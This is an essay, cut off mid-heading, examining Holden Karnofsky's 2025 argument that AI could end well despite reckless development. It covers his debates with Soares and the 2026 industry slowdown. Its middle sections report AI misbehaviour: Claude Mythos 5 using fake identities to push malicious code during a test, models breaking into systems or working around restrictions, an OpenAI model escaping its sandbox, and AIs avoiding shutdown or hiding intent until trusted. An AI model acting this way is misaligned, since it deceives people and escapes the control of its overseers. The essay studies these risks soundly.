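# Holden Karnofsky's 2025 account of how AI could go acceptably well

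## What did Karnofsky claim in 2025, and where did the idea come from?

Holden Karnofsky, a former head of a large philanthropic foundation who now works at the AI company Anthropic, argues that humanity is handling the arrival of advanced AI about as badly as it can, and that the outcome may well be fine anyway. He made the case in July 2025 in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview of about four and a half hours with Rob Wiblin, released on 30 October that year. He rated humanity's performance "pretty close to a 0" on a scale of 0 to 10. Yet he saw no great reason to expect a civilisation-ending catastrophe if developers end up with AI that is highly capable and broadly cooperative. The podcast's written summary gives his overall odds as roughly 50/50 that things go well even if people stay reckless. Because going well requires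 more than survival, his odds of avoiding outright catastrophe should be at least that good.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Because that is hard to pin down, Karnofsky uses a measurable substitute, AI that can do AI research about as well as good human researchers. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to act as its makers intend, and an AI with goals they did not intend is misaligned. "Human-level-ish" is his term for AI that roughly matches people, with different strengths and weaknesses, and does not greatly exceed them. Most of his optimism is about such systems, and he is much less sure about what comes after them.

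Karnofsky's low score reflects a concern specific to AI. He told 80,000 Hours that with almost any other technology, he would be happy for people to race ahead and fix problems as they appear. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks it could be the second species, after humans, able to transform the world, and because companies are building it as fast as they can without having settled what it will value or whom it will obey. He said that if everyone shared his view, the world would probably pause AI development and then demand a strong safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe) before anyone went further.

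### The speaker and his stake

Karnofsky came to AI from charity work. He co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and then Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving that has directed more than $4 billion in grants. He led the foundation for seven years, and during four of those years he also sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic. The company did not announce the hire, but Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it in *Fortune* the following month, and a spokesperson confirmed it.

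Karnofsky's title is "member of technical staff", which nearly everyone at Anthropic holds. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and advises the company on preparing for risks from advanced AI. Much of this work concerns the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published plan that ties each level of AI capability to the protections it calls for. He also leads on threat modelling (working out what harms advanced AI might do and what defences each would require) and helps set security priorities. At the time of the interview, he hoped to persuade the company to adopt a plan against people using AI to seize power.

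Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens of millions of dollars, possibly the hundreds of millions, and asked whether that much money might bias his judgement. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the concern was "totally legitimate". He said that he does not care about money and that Anthropic's success would hardly change how he lives, but that he did not expect anyone to believe this. "I don't think people should trust me in general," he said, adding that listeners should consider what he might know that they do not, where his view might be distorted, and whether his arguments make sense. He also said that financial incentives are a big deal but not in a completely different category from the ideologies and personal histories that influence everyone's thinking. That may be true, but the owner of a shareholding could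 disclose its size.

In undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good efficiently, Karnofsky wrote that he had no plans to disclose the exact amount of his wife's equity and that readers did not need it. In another comment there, apparently written before he took the Anthropic job, he said Amodei had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge is not legally binding, and none of her equity in OpenAI, where she used to work. If Wiblin's guess at the size of her Anthropic stake is right, the remaining 20% would be worth millions of dollars, possibly tens of millions. Karnofsky objected to readers inferring his opinions from his marriage, writing that people had more than once wrongly assumed on that basis that he agreed with Anthropic on a particular issue.

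The interviewer was not independent either. Wiblin opened by disclosing that Open Philanthropy is the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

Karnofsky published the core of his argument almost two years before Anthropic hired him, so his job there cannot have led him to it. The dates don't rule out his marriage as an influence, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found the company in 2021, before he wrote any of the posts that led to the 2025 interview.

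### From a careful company to a careless world

Those posts began with Karnofsky's difficulty in saying what anyone should do about advanced AI. He believed it could make this the most important century in human history, but an action that helps under one theory of the future can do harm under another. In *AI strategy nearcasting*, Karnofsky (2022) suggested narrowing the question by assuming that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the world, will arrive soon and in a world otherwise much like today's. The simplest version also assumes that it will come from methods companies already use. He adapted the name from "nowcasting", the practice of estimating who would win an election if it were held today.

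He had several reasons for the restriction. An early arrival is the easiest case to imagine in detail, and it would leave people the least time to think once it began. Analysts who repeat the exercise every few years can also see how their recommendations change as the world does, which gives them at least a crude way to learn. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards, and he considered the method far less reliable than good natural science. One reader of the post complained that even the name gave the method unearned credibility, since election and weather nowcasts have track records and nearcasting had none. The complaint seems fair, and it applies to everything Karnofsky built on the method.

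To make the exercise concrete, Karnofsky borrowed an imaginary company, Magma, from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analysis of AI takeover. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. Roughly, it trains a model by giving it a thumbs up or thumbs down on a wide range of tasks until the model becomes very good at earning approval. Cotra had argued that this method carries a major risk of AI takeover unless the developer takes specific precautions. In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma has time to take them because it can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without worrying that a competitor will release a similar but less safe one.

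Karnofsky wrote two more posts about Magma in 2022. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* covered the technical measures the company could use against misalignment and how likely they were to succeed. The other post was about what he called the deployment problem, which is that even if one careful company makes its own AI safe, someone less careful may release a dangerous system. In that post, Karnofsky added a second imaginary actor, an agency with a name that echoes the International Atomic Energy Agency, to track AI projects and act against dangerous ones. Magma would meanwhile strengthen its security and make deals with rivals, including mergers, to ease the pressure to race. It would also have to share what it learned about safety without revealing how to build powerful systems, which is difficult because the same finding often serves both purposes. If all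 this failed, the agency might call on governments to suppress dangerous AI development worldwide, by cyberattack or the threat of military force if necessary.

In the deployment post, Karnofsky argued against a view he thought fairly common, that alignment is a purely technical problem that independent researchers could solve on their own. He doubted there would be a single moment when someone had solved it, and expected a series of alignment problems as systems grew more capable. But his scenario made favorable assumptions. Magma and the agency were both doing their best for humanity, each believed this of the other, and the leading company had months to spare. The industry he described to 80,000 Hours in 2025 is nearly the opposite, with too many players who don't want to slow down.

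In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to work on alignment, gave the field's bleakest view a slogan in a post announcing a new strategy of "Death With Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke, according to a comment that Yudkowsky endorsed, but the pessimism was serious. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a critical reply, interprets him as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. On this reading, he concludes that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival by adopting the mindset of dying with dignity. (On a log-odds scale, raising a chance from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for about as much as raising it from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, so effort is still worthwhile when the chances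 are tiny.) The reply accepts for the sake of argument that doom is very likely and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but rejects the mindset as demotivating.

Karnofsky challenged pessimism about AI in *Success without dignity*, which he posted in March 2023. His earlier success stories had relied on a leading AI company and a monitoring organisation making many good choices, but this one didn't require anyone to behave especially well. He imagined that the communities and research fields working on existential risk from misaligned AI would grow no further in size or influence and would produce no very surprising insights. Even then, he saw a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover, which he put at above 10% in a footnote.

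The footnote's figure, a chance above 10%, contradicts near-certain doom, but takeover could still be by far the most likely outcome. Karnofsky thought the ordinary way of training AI would probably be dangerous by default. He also limited the post to the risk of takeover.

Karnofsky argued in part that the burden of proof is on anyone who is certain of an AI takeover, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and assuming that people handle AI badly does not narrow down the future very much. One commenter replied that Karnofsky had the default backwards. The commenter wrote that the inventors of revolutionary technologies, such as social media, have rarely shown much foresight about the long-run consequences, and that people have never controlled technological progress. On that view, a good outcome requires a radical change for the better, not just the absence of an accident. The commenter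 also conceded that neither side could get far by arguing from defaults, which seems right. Both sides have to argue mainly from how hard alignment is and how fast AI improves.

Karnofsky sketched an answer to those questions. He thought aligning human-level-ish AI might turn out to be easy or extremely hard. If it were easy, safe systems could come to outnumber dangerous ones and help people deal with whatever followed. He granted that many readers would find this picture vague and wishful. He also argued that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" up close, citing the eradication of smallpox, the fall in the cost of solar power, and the absence of any nuclear detonation outside testing since 1945. He wrote that a bednet with gaping holes may still help, and that the person under it may never catch malaria.

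Karnofsky listed the main objections himself. AI might shoot past human level before anyone had useful, safe systems to work with. Human-level ability might be very hard to get without ambitious, misaligned goals, as Nate Soares of MIRI had argued to him at length. Or a few misaligned AIs might cause a catastrophe even when safe ones greatly outnumbered them. Karnofsky judged each of these less than 50% likely. That is a weaker defence than it looks. If each objection had a 40% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that at least one was true would be 78%. They are probably not independent, and none of them would make catastrophe certain. Still, the calculation shows how he could find every argument for doom unconvincing and yet commit himself only to a figure above 10%.

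Karnofsky did not want the post to make anyone relax. He wrote that people who think only a miracle can save us tend to conclude that nothing matters except buying time and finding brilliant researchers with unexpected ideas. If the outcome is open, much ordinary work is worth doing, including security, standards and staying on good terms with regulators. He suspected that some people preferred to believe in the need for a miracle because it excused them from this ordinary work. His 2025 enthusiasm for modest, practical safety measures comes directly from this part of the post.

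### Less dignity, more hope

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he still felt "pretty good" about the 2023 post. Around the time he started at Anthropic, he had also written a sequel of sorts, "Less Dignity, More Hope", in a Google Doc that he shared privately. Outsiders know the document only from the interview, so they can assess its conclusions but not much of its reasoning.

The lost dignity was that of governments and companies. For a while in 2023, Karnofsky thought the world was starting to take the danger seriously. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, went public with their fears and signed a statement on the risk of extinction with the heads of the top AI companies. Britain then held an international summit that gave some of these worries official recognition. Afterwards, he said, even moderate attempts at regulation met "incredible hostility" and failed.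 He also complained about an attempt to stop American states from regulating AI when there was no federal regulation to take its place. Companies, he said, were doing "kind of crazy stuff" without much consequence. His example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had started calling itself MechaHitler. The Grok episode and the fight over state laws both happened in mid-2025, some months after he wrote the memo, so by July he had more to complain about.

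He considered the hopeful half more controversial. He thought the technology had turned out somewhat better than he had feared, mainly because AI had by then spent more than two years capable enough to be worth studying but not capable enough to take over. He called this good news, though "not amazing news", and did not know how much longer that period would last.

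## How could a badly handled transition still end well?

Karnofsky divides the route to a good outcome into two phases. In the first, developers get a great deal of useful work from human-level-ish AIs, either because most of them are not trying to take over or because they could not if they tried. In the second, people use that work to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. For this to work, the first AIs able to replace researchers must be safe enough to use, and there must be a long enough period in which they are useful but not yet overwhelming.

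Discussing the first phase, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that plenty of humans would take over the world if they could, and that most of them settle for enjoying life and following the rules. He reasoned that AIs with bad or mixed motives might do the same if they were no more capable than people and someone was watching them. In a private memo that Wiblin read from, Karnofsky imagined being such an AI, with three other AIs watching him and someone probing his brain. He thought his cause would feel "pretty hopeless". He granted that a sufficiently superhuman AI could defeat these measures.

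In the second phase, AIs would work partly on alignment research and partly on documenting the risks so thoroughly that politicians act on them. AIs might also invent ways to enforce agreements between rivals who do not trust each other, or tools that detect dangerous AI much as antivirus software detects malicious programs. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky argued that this work would not have to keep pace with AI progress for long. It might be enough to produce one decisive demonstration of danger, or one alignment method that takes few resources and keeps working as AI improves.

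In an invented example, a million copies of an AI, each working at the speed of one human researcher, would do 250,000 person-years of work in three months. Karnofsky spoke of thousands or even millions of person-years, and reaching one million in three months would take four times as many copies, or copies four times as fast. If a company assigned only one copy in a hundred to safety, those copies would do 2,500 person-years of safety work.

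Measuring AI research in person-years also overstates how quickly it can make progress. In an earlier interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky argued that humans with 100 years to spare would have a good chance of making AI safe, so an automated workforce would have a good chance of doing it quickly. But 100 years also gives people time to run one experiment, learn from it and design the next, and a million researchers working in parallel cannot fit all of that into a few months. Karnofsky admitted that there was "a lot to hate about this idea", since it leaves the problem until the world is changing fastest.

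### Why the first AIs might not want power

Karnofsky concedes that today's AIs are misaligned. They cheat on coding tasks, and users can talk them out of their rules. But he thinks an AI can care more about fun and less about health than its makers wanted without trying to take over the world. He uses "misaligned power-seeking", a term from a report by Joe Carlsmith, only for misaligned AIs that also try to gain power. He told 80,000 Hours that Yudkowsky seems to see little distance between misalignment and power-seeking, whereas he sees "a huge gap". He said that people have plenty of ugly and contradictory drives and still do useful work together. He also does not find that smarter people are more single-minded.

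Even colleagues use the word "aligned" differently. A few months after Karnofsky said that current language models clearly were not aligned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), called most of them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, though he was very worried about future ones.

Karnofsky expects little power-seeking mainly because of how companies train their models. He once assumed that developers would need reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long, open-ended tasks, such as telling an AI to make money however it liked and rewarding it according to the profit. He still considers the prospect of such training the best argument for expecting power-seeking. In practice, companies prefer the shortest and most easily checked tasks that get results, mostly in coding and AI research, and these have taken them further than he expected.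 He compared the training to a career in software engineering, which may teach someone to cheat and play office politics but gives no practice in taking over the world. Natural selection, by contrast, rewarded humans over whole lifetimes, including those who spent decades gathering power before using it.

If training on short tasks is enough to produce AI that can do AI research, the faster arrival of such AI is safer in one respect, because developers will have had less need for open-ended training. Karnofsky was not confident that short tasks would be enough, and he said nobody knows how a habit of faking success on small tasks will generalise.

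Karnofsky also pointed to the time AI had already spent near human level. The blog Wait But Why and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both used a chart that puts a bird, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein on one scale of intelligence, with the two humans so close together that AI would quickly pass both. Karnofsky called the chart "just falsified". He estimated that AI reached bird level no earlier than GPT-2, an OpenAI model of about 2019, and had passed the village idiot by GPT-4 in 2023. It was still not superintelligent two and a half years later.

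AI's two and a half years in the human range show that anyone who expected it to cross that range in days was wrong. They are weaker evidence about the shape of the chart, because on Karnofsky's own dates the climb from bird to village idiot took about four years, so the human stretch is not unusually wide. He allowed that the chart might still be roughly right about the direction of things.

### The case that useful AI must seek power

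Soares thinks the danger comes from the work that Karnofsky wants AIs to do. Karnofsky (2023) wrote up a long exchange between them in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and Soares reviewed the text and broadly endorsed its account of his view. They discussed an AI that could advance alignment research with new insights of its own.

To make the disagreement concrete, Karnofsky invented a training process he considered unusually safe. Developers take a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and train it to predict text. They then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like one alignment researcher, Alice. Both men agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe.

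According to Soares, the trouble starts when the research reaches questions that nobody has faced before, because the AI can no longer predict Alice by copying what she did last time. It has to learn the general habits she relies on, such as asking what she is really trying to achieve, gathering knowledge and resources that could serve many purposes, and removing obstacles. These are examples of convergent instrumental subgoals, which help with almost any final goal. An AI that lacks them will produce work that looks like Alice's but makes no progress.

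An AI that is good at pursuing goals is dangerous unless it also reliably avoids acts that its makers would find obviously unacceptable, and Soares thinks this restraint is much harder to learn. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals effectively. It contains less evidence about why people behave decently, because a prudent villain and a kind person often act alike. Even someone bent on conquering the world would not usually murder strangers for their money. An AI can also often correct its mistakes in pursuing a goal, because it can notice that it isn't making progress, but nothing similar corrects its mistakes about what is off limits. The AI may also change its goals as it reflects on them. Soares was about 85% confident in this argument.

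Karnofsky replied that a realistic amount of training might be enough to rule out egregious acts. He also thought that alignment research might need much narrower abilities than Soares supposed, so an AI could excel at it while being unreflective and rather dumb in other ways. Much of this rests on his sense of how creative work happens, and he said that with more thought he might become around 70% confident in Soares's view. A later reviewer of the post objected that Karnofsky was relying on the imitation being bad, and that an imitation bad enough to be safe might also be too bad to be useful. The reviewer still did not think that either side had a decisive case. That seems right, since both men relied mostly on intuition about an AI that did not exist.

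Yudkowsky and Soares put a broader case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, between the recording of Karnofsky's interview and its release. They argue that developers grow AIs through training rather than design them, so an AI's eventual drives will be only loosely related to the behaviour its makers rewarded. They also argue that an AI that gets good enough at hard problems will act as though it wants things, and that a superintelligence whose wants differ even slightly from ours would use up what people need to live, without any malice. They reject the plan for phase 2 because they think an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with it. Karnofsky shares much of their fear of superintelligence, so the dispute is largely over whether AI will first reach a stage when it can help with alignment and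 is not yet too dangerous to use.

In the dialogue, Karnofsky suggested that Soares should worry less if AIs trained by roughly the methods of the time became the leading contributors to respectable alignment papers while still seeming silly in other ways. He said that he himself should worry more if AIs were often the lead authors of papers as interesting as the average *Science* or *Nature* paper but did nothing comparable in alignment. Soares doubted that such evidence would be clear, because he considers much of what passes for alignment research hopeless.

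The headline of Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) seems relevant, but a headline is weak evidence, and fixing ten failures falls well short of the original research the two men had in mind. The same headline adds that Claude tried to cheat 2.4% of the time.

### What the models did in 2026

In July 2025, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that researchers were looking for ambitious AIs and not finding many. The closest cases were a version of Claude that resisted losing its concern for animals and some models that did strange things to avoid shutdown, which he found hard to interpret. He had not seen an AI try to set up a copy of itself that nobody could turn off, or put money into its own account. Those two behaviors are a rough test for later events.

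A year later, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its cyber safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used invented identities to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

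The model seems to have done this to complete its assignment, so the incident does not meet Karnofsky's test for power-seeking. It is still worse than faking a test result. The model deceived a stranger and sought access that nobody had given it. It did so during a bounded task with a clear answer, the kind Karnofsky hoped would not encourage such conduct. Soares's theory fits the behaviour better, since the developer was an obstacle that the model set about removing. Confusion about what was real does not fully explain the behaviour either. When the institute replayed the scenario for its October 2026 study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training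 or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

Mistaken beliefs and poor judgement are a more plausible explanation than ambition for the four break-ins covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet. But Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, which the company found only while preparing material for an outside evaluator. A much wider search, starting from 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

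Anthropic described more lapses in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. The behavior looks like excessive persistence in finishing a task, which is a failure of control but, on its own, little evidence of power-seeking.

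The other half of phase 1 is whether AIs could take over if they tried. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report.

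So the review is not evidence for or against power-seeking. It supports Karnofsky's expectation that near-human AIs would be unable to take over, but for the reason least likely to last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AIs might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

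Good behaviour proves little because, as Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, the best strategy for a power-seeking AI might be to do nothing wrong and wait for people to put it in charge. He thought the models of 2025 were too flaky to be hiding anything. That reason for reassurance weakens as models become more reliable.

### How long would the useful period last?

The AIs that supply the labour for phase 2 could also cut it short. Karnofsky gave about even odds that, if individual AIs come to match good human researchers, the following 6 to 12 months would bring at least as much AI progress as the previous several years, which he calls a capabilities explosion. Later in the interview, he gave the same odds to a more extreme outcome, a "godlike superhuman intelligence within a year". The second outcome ought to be less likely than the first, so these odds are better read as expressions of deep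 uncertainty than as measurements.

Karnofsky explained the uncertainty with a thought experiment about a company that has a few dozen outstanding researchers and suddenly hires a million more. Sceptics say that little would change, because the company would have no more computing power for experiments and training. He replied that companies already compete fiercely for individual researchers, which would make no sense if talent did not matter. He added that a company with a million of them would reorganise around work that needs less computing power. Another objection is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. He answered that AI would increase the number of researchers by far more than it grew over the past 50 years.

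If the shortage of computing power holds back a million automated AI researchers, people will have more time to work on safety, but fewer AI copies will be able to run and they will perform fewer alignment experiments. Ample computing power would allow much more of this work but leave very little time for it. Karnofsky wrote in *Success without dignity* that there might be "mere months" between human-level-ish AI and something far more capable, and that this could still be enough. He thought the prospects were better if AIs first multiplied in number than if each one quickly became much cleverer.

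Some acceleration has already begun. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

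Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. The estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Readers also have to take a good deal on trust because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

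Two years of progress in one is still slower than the explosion Karnofsky described. If "several years" means at least three, a company would need at least three times the old pace to fit that progress into 12 months, and at least six times to fit it into 6. But his forecast started from AIs that fully match human researchers, and Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace before reaching that point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated that full self-improvement might be less than a year away, while allowing that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The years near human level that encouraged Karnofsky in 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how much longer that period will last.

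Companies can still choose to lengthen the period. Cotra noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Companies can also choose what their AIs work on. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that it would matter a great deal whether a company first used powerful AIs to make later ones safe or simply to rush ahead.

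### Many ways to fail

Wiblin doubted the whole scenario for a simpler reason. Even if AI were aligned, other dangers would remain, including people using AI to seize power, disruptive inventions, and the mistreatment of AIs that might have feelings. If five independent dangers each had a 20% chance of ruining everything, the chance of escaping all five would be 33%. Soares reasons similarly. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that success means clearing a variety of technical, political and moral hurdles, and he told Karnofsky that his extreme pessimism came from the number of ways to fail.

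Karnofsky answered that the dangers are not independent, because capable and cooperative AIs would help with all of them. That is a good reply if phase 1 works, but if it fails, the same dependence makes all the dangers worse. He also said that most of the dangers would do harm without ending civilisation, as the industrial revolution did. He considered a permanent human takeover a serious risk but put its probability below 50%, partly because even an average head of state with that much power would probably want a prosperous world. Yet he had said earlier in the interview that the people who want to take over the world are disproportionately bad.

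In the conversation, Karnofsky sounded slightly more hopeful than the 50/50 in the podcast's summary. He told 80,000 Hours that "we'll probably get a happy ending even if we do a horrible job", but he called this a subjective guess and gave no number. Shortly before, he had said "more than 50/50" about the narrower case in which well-behaved AIs hold most of the resources. In the same exchange, he said he did not know whether a happy ending was easier to imagine overall than a sad one.

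## Do partial safety measures help while other companies race?

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the idea of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma "explains almost nothing" about AI risk. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Many people who worry about AI think every company would like to slow down but none dares to do it alone, so a company that joins the race is part of the problem. Karnofsky thinks too many of the people building AI don't believe in the dangers or don't care about them. He suspects some would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of owning the most successful business in history.

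The diagnosis matters to Karnofsky because it affects whether his own job is ethical. He accepts that people shouldn't litter, since the world would be cleaner if everyone who thinks as they do stopped, but that reasoning fails when nobody else's choice follows yours. If Anthropic dropped out, he said, its rivals would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier. He then imagined that everyone who considers AI extremely dangerous stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, mostly from the loss of their talent, while the investment went to others. He would welcome the slower pace but thought the world would be worse off overall.

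Wiblin replied that the dilemma may have been real around 2019, when a few companies led by worried people faced almost no competition. Karnofsky partly agreed, but he thought that even then a withdrawal would have caused only a moderate delay, and that people would have done little with the time. Wiblin also suggested that today's leaders might be more frightened than they admit. Karnofsky didn't believe this, saying he had a fair idea of what they say in different settings. He would be embarrassed if it were true, and astonished if it were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people developing AI in China.

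### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026). They didn't ask for a pause. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the signers warned that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down on its own, a situation close to a prisoner's dilemma. They included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

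Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had also paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal does say that a pause in September came "at a real competitive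 cost".

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Karnofsky's boss at Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using perplexity as a limit. He argued that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that limiting the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, where he sees greater risks of misalignment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports one of his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores lower on Anthropic's index of overall ability, 137 against 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

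The pause is better evidence against Karnofsky's diagnosis than any of the statements, because OpenAI gave something up. But it doesn't show that he misread people in 2025, since OpenAI stopped after a frightening incident that may have changed its leaders' minds. The agreement also has limits. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described AI leaders as still split over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it, and the signature from Meta's chief scientist doesn't show that Zuckerberg agrees.

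The prisoner's dilemma is also an inexact description. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if all the others stopped, so only enforcement could help. A company that would prefer to slow down alongside the others mainly needs assurance that they will. OpenAI's proposal, which has no inspector and no penalty, could work among companies like that, but it could not bind the players Karnofsky had in mind, who want to win.

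### From one company to the others

If some companies will race regardless, a careful company has to influence them or make the world safer without their cooperation. Of the three ways Karnofsky described to do this, he likes exporting best. A company takes a promising safety measure, then finds and fixes all the ways it breaks until the burden is small enough for competitors to adopt the measure or regulators to require it. The money, speed or staff time a company gives up to be safer is its safety tax, and Karnofsky thinks a small tax can bring a large benefit. He compared the process to solar power, which needed subsidised research at first and later became competitive on its own.

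Karnofsky's example of a safety measure that spread through the whole industry is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give the answers people rate highly. He acknowledged the objection that it spread because it makes AI more useful, which would make it a commercial innovation rather than a safety measure. Constitutional Classifiers are a harder test of whether safety measures spread. Anthropic developed these filters to stop users from talking a model out of its rules, and had to work first on getting them to function and then on making them affordable. Competitors also get less commercial benefit from copying them.

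The second route is competition for staff. Karnofsky said many of Anthropic's best people work there because they want to take safety measures even when these put the company at a disadvantage, and that their talent gives the company the slack to do so. Competitors that want to hire such people then have to look responsible too. Wiblin worried that fiercer competition would use up the slack. Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility" and said he didn't know whether Anthropic would still be at the frontier in a few years.

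A company can also disclose what its models do and how people use them, which helps even if no competitor follows. Both routes worked in the exchange over perplexity, though Anthropic was the follower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's scores first. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Anthropic's Kaplan then wrote that he was "responding in kind".

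### The lesson of the eggs

Karnofsky's confidence in exporting safety measures to other companies owes a good deal to Open Philanthropy's work on farm animal welfare. When the foundation began funding this work, many activists were staging protests with fake blood, handing out leaflets about veganism and hoping for an eventual ban on factory farming. The foundation hired Lewis Bollard, who favoured going directly to companies. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs, and once a few had agreed, others followed quickly. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that companies had kept "like 50%, maybe more" of the pledges, and that companies that broke theirs faced more protests. He said this was probably the foundation's most successful programme.

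Karnofsky thinks corporate campaigning for animals worked because the request was cheap for the companies and made a real difference to the animals. In government, by contrast, every interested party fights over every line of a law. He doesn't regard corporate campaigns as a substitute for regulation, and said he saw no way to get AI risk down to a low level without government. He complains that people neglect cheap improvements while "going for the home run".

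Karnofsky conceded that AI companies are bigger than food companies and better able to ignore protesters. He also thought more of the work in AI would be deciding what to ask for, since nobody has yet worked out the equivalent of a cage-free standard for most of the dangers. Wiblin offered xAI as a counterexample. The press had covered its MechaHitler episode widely, yet the company was still operating and apparently still hiring. Karnofsky replied that even xAI had a safety policy and took some precautions, and that the world is still safer if the leading companies do more than the stragglers than if nobody does anything.

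A bigger difference between cage-free campaigns and AI safety campaigns is how much partial success helps. A hen let out of a cage is better off even if other farms keep their cages, so a campaign that wins over half the industry does about half the good. But a disaster caused by one AI company could harm the customers of all the others, so safety pledges kept by only half the companies might do much less than half the good.

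### Does the side with more resources win?

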